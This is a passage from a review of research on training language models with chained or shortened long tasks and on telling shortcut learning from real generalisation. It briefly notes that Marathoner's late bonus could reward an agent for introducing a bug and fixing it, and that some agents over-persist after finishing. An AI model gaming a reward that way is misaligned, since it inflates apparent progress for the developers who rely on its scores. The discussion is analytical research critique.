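| Qwen3-1.7B | New arithmetic problems (accuracy) | 14% | 77% | 85% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HotpotQA (F1) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The smaller model improved more on the task it practised when trained by imitation than by reinforcement learning, but it improved less on real questions. Most of the studies here found that reinforcement learning generalises better than imitation. The main exception is Ma and Anand, whose models learned to combine skills from supervised examples. Reinforcement learning added only 2.1 percentage points within 64 attempts and nothing when the models had 256 or more.

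These results show that a model trained to connect facts about an invented world can also connect facts about the real one, but they don't show whether it would stay accurate over 50 steps. HotpotQA questions need two facts, and even the hardest of the five collections goes up to only six hops. PhantomWiki questions need as many as nine, so the real tests were mostly shorter than the training. Training on real multi-hop questions still worked better than training on invented ones.

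Kabra and colleagues saw less consistent gains in the larger models they tried, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which were already good at these questions. Limited memory forced them to train these models with fewer attempts per question, so the cause could be either the models' ability or the weaker training. The cause matters because nearly all the controlled experiments on combining skills used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A larger model may have already learned from its original training data how to combine skills, in which case artificial practice would add little. Xu and colleagues saw gains from linked pairs of maths problems in models of up to 30 billion parameters, which suggests that some benefit remains at that size. But the models already knew the subject well, so nobody could say which combinations were new to them.

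## Training agents on joined software tasks

A model can work through a chain of maths problems in a few minutes, and nothing changes except its own text. A software agent may work for hours, running commands, reading the output and editing files that it will need later, and it can test its work as it goes. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied chaining to this kind of work with Marathoner, a model with 9 billion parameters that can keep working on a hard task for more than ten hours.

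### From code changes to 40-hour tasks

The atomic tasks come from past changes to open-source software. Zhang and colleagues collected 10,000 projects from GitHub and picked out 100,000 pull requests that added substantial new features. Half of these added more than 1,000 lines of code.

Zhang and colleagues turn a pull request into a task by taking the project's code as it stood just before the change and asking the agent to write the new feature. The instruction is usually the first comment on the pull request. The tests that came with the original change check whether the feature works, and the project's older tests check whether the agent has broken anything else. The agent scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. It starts on a clean Linux machine without the tools the project needs, because the researchers regard setting those up as part of the job.

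A chained task combines five of these tasks at random, with their instructions and tests unchanged. The agent has 40 hours to finish it, compared with 20 for the hardest single tasks.

The small model, Qwen3.5-9B, first learned to imitate a much larger one, Kimi K3. Kimi K3 attempted 50,000 single tasks and 3,000 chained ones in each of three harnesses, and the 40,820 attempts that passed every test became the training data. Qwen3.5-9B then trained by reinforcement learning on 5,000 other single tasks and 3,000 chains, with eight attempts at each.

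The second stage adds a bonus for useful work late in an attempt. Another language model divides the record of the attempt into phases and judges whether each contains an exceptionally valuable action, such as finding and fixing a hidden bug. If such a phase falls in the second half, the attempt earns an extra 0.5, whether or not it passes the tests. An agent that introduces a serious bug and fixes it near the end can score 1.5, while one that never made the mistake may score only 1. Zhang and colleagues found that a bonus of 0.8 lowered the final results, and they suspect it drew the model away from getting the task right.

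### What these chains can teach

The five tasks are independent, so the agent could do them in any order. The chain gives it practice at continuing after it finishes a task, switching between projects and remembering that it has instructions left, but not at planning across dependencies, such as choosing a database design that four later features will have to use. By Huang and colleagues' measure of depth, a chain of five independent tasks is only as deep as its deepest task, because an agent could in principle work on all five in the same turn.

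The real dependencies are inside the atomic tasks. In one example, Marathoner rewrote part of Qiskit, a quantum-computing library, in Rust. It worked for 11.8 hours and made 1,273 tool calls over 872 steps. At step 835, it confirmed that a function it had written earlier was still returning a placeholder value of zero. Long projects require finding unfinished work from hundreds of steps earlier, and in this example that work was part of a single pull request.

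Completing a chain must also be extremely difficult. If nearly all of Kimi K3's successes were on single tasks, it passed every test in roughly 27% of its attempts at them. At that rate it would get five random tasks right in about 0.14% of attempts, so only about a dozen of the 40,820 successful attempts would be chains. The small model would then have learned almost nothing about chains by imitation. Reinforcement learning would have had the same problem, because even if the small model matched its teacher on single tasks, all eight attempts at a chain would fail in about 99% of groups.

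Zhang and colleagues don't report how often either model completed a chain, so the true rates may be higher. If they were anywhere near this low, most of what the model learned from chains must have come through the late bonus. Successes have also been scarce in other work on long tasks. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports that only about 0.2% of attempts were usable for training when the reward depended on the outcome alone, compared with about 95% under its proposed method.

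### How much did chaining add?

Zhang and colleagues added each of their three techniques separately to a plain version of the same two-stage training. FrontierSWE has 17 very hard software problems, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 varied command-line tasks.

| Training | FrontierSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3.5-9B) | 10.2 | 27.3 |
| Plain two-stage training | 22.7 | 51.3 |
| Plain, with chaining | 24.9 | 54.8 |
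| Plain, with several harnesses | 24.1 | 53.7 |
| Plain, with the late bonus | 24.6 | 54.4 |
| All three techniques | 26.4 | 57.2 |

The whole pipeline improved the model greatly, but about four fifths of the gain came from plain training on realistic software tasks. Chaining by itself added 2.2 points on FrontierSWE and 3.5 on Terminal-Bench. The separate gains from the three techniques add up to 5.5 and 9.0 points, but using them together added only 3.7 and 5.9, so the model seems to learn some of the same things from each.

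The 2.2-point gain on FrontierSWE is too small to mean much, because the benchmark has only 17 problems and solving one more would add 5.9 points. The gain on Terminal-Bench is more convincing, at about three tasks, but Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error for either.

Their experiment with different chain lengths gives some idea of the noise. All the models in it had the late bonus and several harnesses.

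| Tasks per chain | FrontierSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.8 | 54.1 |
| 3 | 24.4 | 54.7 |
| 5 | 26.4 | 57.2 |
| 7 | 25.2 | 56.3 |
| 9 | 24.8 | 55.9 |

The model trained on chains of two tasks scored slightly lower on both tests than the model trained with the late bonus and no chaining. Short chains seem unlikely to do harm, so differences of about a point are probably noise. Zhang and colleagues say scores peaked at chains of five because shorter chains are too easy and longer ones too unlike the tests. They may be right, but if they chose five because it did best on these two tests, the headline scores are slightly inflated.

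A bigger problem is that the comparison may be unfair. Zhang and colleagues don't say what, if anything, replaced the 3,000 chains in plain training. If nothing did, the model trained with chains had more tasks to practise on, including 15,000 atomic tasks that the other model never saw. In a separate experiment of theirs, increasing the number of reinforcement-learning tasks from 1,000 to 8,000 steadily improved both scores. Attempts at chains probably also use more computation. A proper control would train on the same 15,000 tasks without joining them, for the same computing time.

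Xu and colleagues found that training on pairs of maths problems helped only when the problems were linked, which gives some reason to doubt that chaining would produce better results. But their finding may not apply to chains of five software projects, which test persistence far more than two maths problems do.

The scores on other benchmarks suggest that much of the improvement was in ordinary programming. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based mainly on bug reports, the model's score rose from 43.8% to 77.5%. These tasks are far shorter than the *SWE-Marathon* projects, yet the reinforcement-learning stage helped more on them than on any of the other four benchmarks. On *SWE-Marathon* itself, the score rose from 0 to 2.9 after imitation and to 8.2 after reinforcement learning, equivalent to between one and two projects out of 20. Any progress on such projects is encouraging for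 a small model. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test the effect of chaining by itself on *SWE-Marathon*, so it's unknown whether chaining contributed to this gain.

### Joining skills that fit together

*Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a way to chain software tasks so that each one sets up the next. The system, SkillSynth, starts from tens of thousands of "skills" that people have published online. A skill is a set of instructions, often with code, for doing one kind of job on the command line.

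A language model identifies the situations in which each skill can be used and the situations that result. For example, extracting sound from a video requires a video file and produces an audio file, which a transcription skill needs. Fan and colleagues built a graph of 57,214 skills by linking each skill to others that can start from its result. A program then picks a path of up to seven skills through the graph, favouring skills it has used less often. One agent plans a task around the path, and another writes the instruction, files, tests and reference solution. The task is usable only if the reference solution passes the tests.

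Of 3,721 paths, 3,560 produced usable tasks. These cost an average of $27.30 each, a small fraction of the usual prices Barber and Denain's interviewees gave.

Fan and colleagues compared these tasks with single-skill tasks and with tasks built from random combinations of two to seven skills. They trained Qwen3-32B to imitate another model's attempts at each kind of task.

| Tasks built from | Tasks never solved in three attempts | Terminal-Bench 1.0 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
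|---|---|---|---|
| One skill | 16% | 25.4 ± 1.8 | 21.3 ± 2.8 |
| Random skills | 27% | 30.8 ± 1.8 | 25.8 ± 2.8 |
| A path through the graph | 38% | 33.8 ± 3.1 | 29.6 ± 1.6 |

Paths beat random combinations by 3.0 points on the first test and 3.8 on the second. The margins of error overlap, so neither difference is reliable by itself, but the evidence is somewhat stronger because both favor paths. Random combinations had already beaten single skills by 5.4 and 4.5 points, so more than half of the total gain came from combining skills, even without a sensible order.

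Fan and colleagues say random combinations work less well because the skills don't lead into one another. The agents that write the tasks tend to turn such a combination into a list of small requirements, so a task can combine seven skills and still take few steps. Marathoner's chains avoid this problem because each of the five pieces is a complete task with its own tests.

It isn't clear that dependencies made the difference, though. The tasks from the graph were also harder, and attempts at them covered 19% more distinct pairs of situation and skill than attempts at random combinations. Fan and colleagues mainly credit this variety. Separating the explanations would require tasks that are equally hard and equally varied, with dependencies in only some of them.

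### Shortening the task instead

Some researchers have taken the opposite approach and made long tasks shorter for the model. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) first tested whether length causes trouble by itself. They built tasks that required the same rules and reasoning and differed only in the number of actions needed to finish. In Sudoku, they controlled this number by changing how many cells were empty, according to *horizon length*, labindex's online index entry on the study. Their main model was Qwen3-1.7B.

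Increasing task length alone made training unstable, and on longer tasks training could collapse completely. Kim and colleagues say this is because complete solutions are rare and it is hard to tell which decisions led to them.

Kim and colleagues let the agent take larger actions that bundle several steps, and they divided the goal into subgoals. These changes made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Models trained this way could also often handle longer tasks than any they had practised, which is known as length generalisation.

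Combining steps into one larger action, such as a script that does the work of ten commands, doesn't automatically make a software agent more reliable. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and a four-step action right 81% of the time (0.95⁴), ten of those actions are as likely to all succeed as 40 single steps. Larger actions help only if the agent performs them more reliably than the separate steps, or if having fewer actions makes it easier to learn which ones were good. An agent that writes all its commands at once also can't read the output of one before choosing the next.

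Models can also develop larger steps without being given them. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Qwen3-4B simplified logic circuits, at first by removing one gate per step. Reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer led it to combine several removals into one step. It correctly applied the two combined steps that training had required in all 42 test circuits with new variable names, and it also formed another kind that training had never required. The model seems more likely to have learned a general operation than to have memorised a string, though simplifying a circuit is a very well-defined task.

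Kim and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, who made their tasks as long as they could. The two are easier to reconcile if the model's success rate is what matters. Motwani and colleagues' curriculum kept success common by starting with short chains. Marathoner mixed its chains with many single tasks, started from a model that had already learned by imitation, and added a bonus that didn't require success. Qwen3-1.7B had much less help. It's also a far smaller model working on puzzles, so its collapse is weak evidence of how a large model would perform on ten hours of programming.

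Shortening tasks carries its own risk, because the model never sees the late consequences of its early choices. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shortening can fail even with unlimited data. The proofs concern agents that learn only from recorded behaviour, but shortening relies on similar assumptions elsewhere. Dividing a task into subgoals assumes that doing each part well produces a good whole. If a design saves an hour on the first day but makes the last feature impossible to build, a model that practises on one day at a time will learn to prefer that design.

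### Reasoning in short stretches

A token limit in training has a similar effect on reasoning. A model rewarded only when it finishes within 16,000 tokens learns to do so, and it often stops at about the same point when the limit is raised. If it does continue, it is reasoning at lengths it never reached in training, and its reasoning tends to become repetitive.

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, avoid this by never asking the model to write for longer at a stretch than it did in training. The model reasons, writes a summary of a paragraph or two, and discards the reasoning. It then starts again from the problem and the summary, and can repeat this as often as the available compute allows. In one example, it has to find the smallest sum of different squares that together use each digit from 1 to 9 once. In its first summary, the model proposes 1, 9, 25, 36 and 784, and it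 begins its next stretch of reasoning by checking those numbers.

Unlike chained maths problems, this training gives the model practice at continuing from saved summaries, so it gets experience of the later stages of a long attempt without generating the whole attempt each time.

After training with a budget of 16,000 tokens, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 40% of the problems from HMMT 2025, a difficult maths competition. It solved nearly 70% with 512,000 tokens, which is 32 times the training budget. Earlier methods mostly stopped improving at three or four times the training budget. The trained model also beat the original on science questions, although it had practised only maths. Some of the improvement comes from working in stretches rather than from the training, because the original model also did better when it worked that way.

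*QED-Nano* (2026) later used the same method to train a small model to prove theorems. The model learned faster and more stably than with ordinary reinforcement learning. When the finished models were limited to a single stretch of work, the two kinds of training gave about the same results.

This length generalisation is impressive, but the method achieves it partly by keeping each stretch similar to those in training and increasing only the number of stretches. Maths problems also suit the method well because the model can drop a bad idea and start again, and it needs only one correct solution. Extra stretches are therefore partly extra attempts. In a software project, every stretch has to leave the code in a state that the next one can use, and a summary that omits the reason for an early decision may cause problems much later.

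### Cutting up long demonstrations

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied a related idea to agents. They collected thousands of records of Claude 4.5 Sonnet reproducing the results of machine-learning papers, a job that can take 12 hours. The records were too long for the context window of the 106-billion-parameter model they wanted to train, so they cut each record into overlapping pieces and put the task description and the paper at the start of every piece. The model learned to imitate the pieces, then practised by reinforcement learning with a time limit that rose from two hours to four and then six.

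Liu and colleagues tested it on PaperBench, which asks an agent to reproduce 20 research papers and has another model grade the code.

| Stage | Average score |
|---|---|
| General fine-tuning only | 38.63 |
| After imitating the pieces | 55.92 |
| Two-hour limit | 57.29 |
| Four-hour limit | 58.65 |
| Six-hour limit | 62.59 |

Training the model to imitate demonstrations produced the biggest gain. It also raised the average number of turns from 115 to 733 and the average running time from 1.5 hours to 8.9. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether cutting the records into overlapping pieces worked better than using only the beginning of each one. The gain therefore reflects the addition of thousands of demonstrations of this same task, and some of it may come from the model working about six times as long.

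Outside PaperBench, the reinforcement-learning stage helped only slightly. After it, the model solved 314 of 500 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, up from 304; 8 of 48 on the hard part of Terminal-Bench, up from 7; and 23 of 300 in a set of security tasks, up from 15. It beat the median human entry in six of 22 machine-learning competitions, up from five. Liu and colleagues describe these four improvements as generalisation, but most are small enough to be due to chance. Training on one kind of very long task seems to have made the agent much better at that kind of task and barely better at others.

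### Agents that keep going for too long

Longer training examples can also teach an agent to work longer than necessary. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on about 59,000 records of another model completing command-line tasks. They trained four versions, one each on the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 tokens of every record, and gave each version eight attempts at every task in the original Terminal-Bench.

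| Tokens used per record | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all eight times | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 24 | 2 | 10 hours |
| 8,000 | 97 | 25 | 5 | 22 hours |
| 12,000 | 111 | 29 | 6 | 35 hours |
| 16,000 | 110 | 26 | 4 | 51 hours |

Training on longer records helped up to 12,000 tokens. The version trained on 4,000 tokens tended to give up too early. The number of successful attempts in which the model recovered from its own failures rose from 61 at 4,000 tokens to 82 at 12,000, but only to 83 at 16,000. The 16,000-token version also showed what Dang and colleagues call over-persistence, in which the agent keeps working unnecessarily, sometimes after it has solved the task. Its successful attempts took 12.7 turns on average, compared with 10.8 for the 12,000-token version.

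Two extra turns is a modest difference, and some of it may arise because the two versions didn't solve exactly the same tasks. Training on 16,000 tokens also had an advantage, since the model succeeded slightly more often on the tasks it could solve at all. The peak at 12,000 tokens is probably specific to this model and these records rather than a general limit, since Marathoner learned from examples of up to 256,000 tokens.

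Dang and colleagues suggest that late stages of a task are harder to learn because attempts have diverged by then, leaving few training examples of any one situation. They therefore train on the first 8,000 tokens of every record, then on longer stretches of only the records whose later parts the model already rates as most probable. With the top three quarters of records and a limit of 16,000 tokens, successful attempts rose from 110 to 126. With the top half, they rose to 122, and training took 23% less time than with all the records.

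The choice of records may matter less than the order of training. At 16,000 tokens, training on the half of the records to which the model assigned the lowest probability gave 120 successes, almost as many as training on the half with the highest. At 12,000 tokens, the choice did make a difference (121 against 112). Training on the beginnings first and the later parts afterwards, much like a curriculum, consistently worked better than training on everything at once.

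Stopping too early is still a common fault. Fan and colleagues analysed their trained agents' failed attempts and found that the agent had skipped part of the instructions in 42% of them and had finished without checking its work at all in 13%. It got stuck repeating the same command in only 5%. Training for persistence is a sensible response to these failures, but a count of failures omits any attempt in which the agent solves the task and then works for another hour, because that attempt counts as a success.

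Marathoner's training could encourage this habit. In a chain, finishing one task nearly always leads to another, and the late bonus rewards valuable actions in the second half of an attempt but never rewards stopping. On FrontierSWE, Marathoner averaged 3.6 hours and 648 tool calls per problem. Zhang and colleagues present this as a sign of endurance, but they don't report how much of that time the agent spent making progress.

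## Where the learned ability breaks

A trained model may fail on longer chains only because they are harder. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it should complete eight-link chains less often than two-link chains, even if it learned exactly the right skill. To show that it learned something narrower, an experiment must either change the conditions without making the task harder, or show that another copy of the same model, trained differently, succeeds under the new conditions.

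### Four steps and then guesswork

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes both kinds of comparison. Its tasks are chains of 4, 8 or 16 operations on tables, such as sorting the rows or removing a column. At every step, the model sees the tables that exist so far and two candidate operations, the right one and another from the same chain. It picks one and writes the tool call, and software does the calculation. A call fails if its input doesn't exist yet or its output already exists. A failed call changes nothing but still counts toward the limit, which is twice the number of steps in the task. These tasks need almost no planning, memory or arithmetic, so they mostly test whether the model can choose the next step.

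Nie and colleagues taught Qwen3-1.7B to imitate correct actions, using 800 examples for each length. The table shows how many of 20 new tasks the model then completed.

| Training | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Four-step chains | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Chains of the same length as the test | 20 | 20 | 17 |

The bottom row shows that a model this small can handle 16 steps. The copy trained on four-step chains failed on longer ones because its training hadn't prepared it for them.

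Accumulating errors can't fully explain the failure either. Nie and colleagues also put the model back on the correct path before every step and asked only for the next action. On 16-step chains, the copy trained on four steps was right 99% of the time in the first four steps, 75% in the next four, then 61%, and 53% in the last four. Picking at random between the two candidates would give about 50%. The model had no earlier mistakes of its own to copy, yet its accuracy began to fall just past the length it was trained on.

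The number of tables on display grows along the chain, so Nie and colleagues tried a compact view that lists every table by name but shows the contents only of those the right operation needs. With this view, the same model completed all 20 eight-step tasks and 18 of the 20 sixteen-step tasks. It could choose the sixteenth operation, but usually not when the contents of all the older tables were in view.

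The compact view also gives the model a strong hint, because software with access to the right answer selects what to hide. To measure the hint's effect, Nie and colleagues named the relevant table in both views. The model then completed 7 of 20 tasks in the full view and 19 of 20 in the compact view, so the hint explains only part of the difference. Prompt length doesn't seem to explain the rest. Adding eight irrelevant tables to eight-step tasks more than quadrupled the prompt's length, but correct choices fell only from 138 to 136 out of 160. Perhaps the chain's own old tables do more harm because the wrong candidates can use them.

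Some of the trouble comes from the ordinary difficulty of the tasks. An 8-billion-parameter model with no training on them also went from 0 to 16 out of 20 when it switched to the compact view at 16 steps.

### Training in one view and testing in the other

In the experiment with the clearest result, Nie and colleagues trained one copy of the model on full views of 800 actions and another on compact views of the same actions, then tested both copies in both views. They ran the experiment three times with the 1.7B model and once with an 8B model. Each test had 50 new tasks of 16 steps.

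| Trained on → tested on | 1.7B, first run | 1.7B, second run | 1.7B, third run | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact → compact | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| Compact → full | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full → full | 45 | 49 | 35 | 50 |
| Full → compact | 24 | 50 | 46 | 50 |

A model trained on the compact view was almost perfect in that view but never completed a task in the full view. The full view's difficulty can't explain this, because copies of the model trained on the full view mostly succeeded there.

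The compact-trained model's mistakes suggest that it learned a shortcut. When it saw the full view in the first run, it chose correctly in only 19% of the steps after the fourth, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Unless many of its calls were malformed, it was consistently picking the wrong operation. In its training, the right operation was always the one whose input was visible. The full view shows every existing table, so a model that relied on this rule might keep choosing operations it had already finished. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

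The compact-trained model also failed to recover in the full view after feedback that a call had failed. In a separate test of the 8B models, Nie and colleagues carried out the first four steps correctly and then inserted one failed call. The full-trained model finished all 50 tasks in each view. The compact-trained model finished 49 in the compact view but none in the full view, where it used all 27 remaining calls.

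Two further experiments show that the problem doesn't depend on the answer leaking into the view. In one, the view showed the two newest tables regardless of which operation was correct. Models trained this way completed 38 to 44 of 50 tasks with that view but only 2 of 50 with the full view. The view still gave some hint, because the newest tables in a chain are usually the relevant ones.

The other experiment removed this problem. Both candidate operations used the same table and would run. The model was told to filter the table if it contained a negative number and otherwise to sort it, so it had to read the contents. Models trained on the compact view got all 100 critical choices right in that view and 59 in the full view. But models trained on the full view got only 49 to 52 right in the full view. The full view may have been too hard to learn from with this much training, so this experiment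 doesn't show whether the compact-trained models did worse there because the full view was harder or because their ability depended on the compact view.

Nie and colleagues trained only by imitating correct actions, and reinforcement learning might produce less fragile behaviour. Model size and general training matter too, since an untuned 27B model completed 16 of 20 full-view tasks at 16 steps. It made at least one failed call in every run but recovered.

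The pattern also did not appear in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. A 27B model trained on compact views matched the reference action 79% of the time in the compact view and 77% in the full view. These views differed in construction from those in the table tasks, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show that training on a compact view doesn't always cause a large drop in performance on the full one.

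### Matching familiar pieces

Long before anyone trained models on chains of tasks, researchers suspected that models solved problems by matching familiar pieces. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) represented multiplications and logic puzzles as graphs of small calculations. After they fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, it was nearly perfect at the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones. Training on worked solutions didn't fix this. The model was right more often when the partial calculations in a problem had appeared in its training data.

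Larger multiplications are also harder, so the failures alone prove little. Stronger evidence comes from a kind of multiplication the model hadn't practised, where 82.3% of its correct answers came with at least one mistake in the working. The model evidently didn't need correct working to reach those answers, and Dziri and colleagues suspect it had memorised many of the products.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, defined pattern matching precisely. In their simplest task, one rule combines two symbols into a hidden result, and a second rule combines that result with a third symbol. Both rules are random lookup tables, so there is no arithmetic to learn. If the pairs AB and CD always lead to the same answer in training when the same third symbol follows, a learner can treat them as interchangeable. The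 "coverage" of the training data is every input that such swaps can produce from a training example.

Small models that Chang and colleagues trained from scratch stayed at chance on inputs outside the coverage. Inside it, they learned faster when more examples supported the swap. If a learner needs *k* shared contexts before it treats two pairs as interchangeable, the number of examples it needs for *n* symbols grows roughly as

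*n*ᶜ, where *c* = 2.5 − 0.5/*k*

The number of examples required grew as a power of the number of symbols. The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the symbols required almost five times as many examples. For three steps, the exponent was 2.58. Making the model about 20 times larger did not change these exponents, but having it write out the intermediate results cut the three-step exponent to 1.76.

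Even with written steps, the models still had trouble when the same input affected the answer by two routes. For example, the second symbol might go into both the first rule and the second. The models did not learn to handle this reliably in a normal amount of training, even when the training data included nearly every possible combination. The linked maths problems give no practice at this, because each answer feeds only into the next problem.

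The coverage limit doesn't apply directly to maths chains, because Chang and colleagues removed every general rule on purpose. They point out that a model can also generalise by learning a property that holds for all inputs, or by reusing one operation at different steps. "Subtract 805" works for any number, so a model that can subtract doesn't need to see every case.

### When the order changes

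Another way to look for shortcuts is to give a model the same facts in a different order. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tested models on logic problems that needed 12 rules. GPT-4-turbo produced a valid proof 96.5% of the time when the rules appeared in the order the proof used them, and 76 to 85% of the time in other orders. PaLM 2-L fell from 88% to as low as 57.5%. Models tended to apply the rules in the order listed, and when the next rule didn't apply yet, they often invented the fact it needed.

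Models also make more mistakes on word problems when the sentences are reordered. In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills, spends half of his remaining bills after he gets home, triples his money and changes it into five-dollar bills. The fact that he lost ten bills on the way home comes after all of this. He should end up with 240 bills, but a model that follows the order of the sentences subtracts the ten bills at the end and gets 290. On 220 such problems, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. Chen and colleagues had searched for orders that made a model fail, so an average reordering would probably cause a smaller drop.

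Changing the order of statements affects newer models much less. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described lines of 4 to 1,024 people with statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then asked about the two people at the ends. Shuffling the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 percentage points. Rewording them as "Bob is behind Amy" lowered accuracy by a further 9 points for GPT-4.1 and 11 points for GPT-5. When GPT-5.4 reasoned at length before answering, its average accuracy rose from 77% to more than 99%, and the rewording made almost no difference.

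Success with 1,024 people is weaker evidence of length generalisation than it appears, because the question has a shortcut. The person at the front of the line appears in only one statement, always as the one in front, so that statement is enough to answer the question. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this and don't present the result as a test of many-step reasoning. Length tests on chained tasks could have the same flaw if a late answer doesn't depend on most of the tasks before it.

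Order still matters in some cases. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) reports that it significantly affected reasoning models on logic problems, though shuffling helped with one type. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that did arithmetic without written steps and treated operations such as subtraction as if order didn't matter. This worked on a fixed template but failed when the premises appeared in random order.

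### Shortcuts by type of chain

How a developer builds a chain determines which shortcuts a model can take. Chains that keep each problem's original numbers let a model recall the problem, a possibility *R-HORIZON* raises. In the fourth problem of the paper's chain about the morning walk, ω is a 13th root of unity that doesn't equal some missing number. Anyone who knows this kind of problem can guess that the number is 1.

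That guess also reveals the third answer. The prompt defines the missing number as the third answer minus 720, so if the number is 1, the model can work out that the third answer is 721 without solving the third problem. In general, when a constant offset links two problems, a model that recognises the second can calculate the answer to the first. Requiring every answer to be correct therefore doesn't fully prevent the shortcut. The way the chains are built makes it possible, but it isn't known whether models actually use it.

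A reward for the last answer alone leaves more room for shortcuts. How much this matters depends on how often a wrong step still leads to a right answer. Dziri and colleagues' analysis of repeated steps gives a way to estimate it. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability *ε*, and a wrong state returns to the right one by luck with probability *c*. Accuracy then levels off at

*c* / (*c* + *ε*)

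however long the chain is. If both are 1%, accuracy never falls below 50%. With no lucky recoveries it would fall to almost zero. High accuracy on very long chains could therefore come from forgiving tasks as well as from careful work. Yes-or-no answers are especially forgiving, while chains of large numbers are much less so.

Independent tasks, such as the five software projects in a Marathoner chain, don't reward a model for carrying results from one task to the next. In *R-HORIZON*, a small model did clearly worse on linked maths problems than on the same number of independent ones. Linking evidently adds a difficulty that independent tasks can't train a model to handle.

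When a chain lists its problems in the order they need to be solved, a model doesn't have to plan and can do well by working down the page, as models tried to do with Thomas's bills. Training on such chains probably strengthens this habit, but the experiments on linked maths problems didn't include a test of the trained models on shuffled chains. Shuffling the problems during training would be easy, since a program already tracks which other answer each problem depends on.

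### Is this just how learning works?

A defender of chained training could reply that every learner does worse outside the conditions it practised in. Someone who learned to drive in an automatic will probably stall a manual, but we wouldn't say they had only learned a shortcut. On this view, the breakdowns come from small models and narrow training data, and should disappear as both improve.

The evidence for this is fairly good. Shuffling the premises caused large drops in performance in 2024 but hardly affected GPT models on Jiang and Zhai's task in 2026. The untuned 27B model mostly succeeded where the 1.7B model trained on short chains always failed. Jiang and Zhai also found that the kind of training matters. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach a 9B model several ways of describing an order, and kept "in front of" and "behind" for testing. The model reached 100% on the practised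 words but scored 56% on the new ones, about the same as before training.

Reinforcement learning, with a reward that included a bonus for giving consistent answers to different wordings, raised accuracy on the new words to 81%, as good as an untrained model three times the size. This isn't a fair comparison of the two kinds of training, because they used different data and amounts of computation, and 81% comes from the better of two runs. The result does show that a model can learn something that carries over to new wordings. But the improvement didn't extend to long lines. In lines of 256 or more people, the model's answers to the two wordings agreed less often than chance would predict.

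Broader data doesn't always help, at least in small amounts. When Nie and colleagues trained the 1.7B model on an equal mix of full and compact views, it completed all ten test tasks in the compact view but only one in the full view. A copy trained only on full views completed eight. The model trained on the mixture seems to have learned the easier compact view and made much less progress on the full one. The mixture halved the number of full views, so more data might well fix this, and ten tasks is a very small test.

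Larger models may also make the problem harder to see without solving it. The untuned 27B model had not practiced on these chains, so its 16 successes came from its general training. If large models are robust mainly because of that general training, chained training could be adding a narrow habit that causes little trouble on familiar tasks. The habit would matter most on tasks unlike anything in the general training, which are the tasks for which developers most need new training data.

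### Telling shortcuts from difficulty

The reply is testable, because the two explanations predict different results when an experiment changes one thing at a time.

| Control | If the new condition is just harder | If the model relies on a shortcut or on its training conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Train a second copy under the new condition, with the same amount of practice | The second copy also fails | The second copy succeeds |
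| Restore the correct state before each step | Accuracy doesn't drop at any particular length | Accuracy drops where the training lengths end |
| Change the offset so that a familiar problem gets a new number | Accuracy falls only as much as it does on the altered problem alone | The model often gives the original problem's answer |
| Replace an earlier answer with a wrong one | Later answers change to match | Later answers stay the same |
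| Print the linked problems in a random order | Chained training still gives an advantage | The advantage mostly disappears |

The first control is the most useful, but a failure by the second copy is hard to interpret because more practice might have been enough. This problem arose when the full-view models had to choose between filtering and sorting. The second control can also mislead if later steps really are harder, for example because they involve more tables. Nie and colleagues' case is convincing because they used both controls, and the copy trained on 16-step chains was right in 99% of its choices along the correct path.

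Replacing an earlier answer is probably the best way to test whether a model is working through a maths chain or recalling answers. If the model uses the third answer to solve the fourth problem, changing the third answer should change the fourth answer in a predictable way. If it has recalled the fourth answer, it will give the same one as before. The tester should tell the model to accept the replacement, because a good model might otherwise correct it and give the original fourth answer, which would look the same as recall.

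Average scores can hide the differences these controls are meant to detect. In Jiang and Zhai's experiment, GPT-5-mini scored 70% on the original statements and 72% on the reworded ones, but in a third of the pairs it got one version right and the other wrong. GPT-4.1 was right on 77.5% of the original questions about 1,024 people, but it answered both versions correctly in only 57% of pairs. Testers therefore need to count how often the model gets the same problem right under both conditions.

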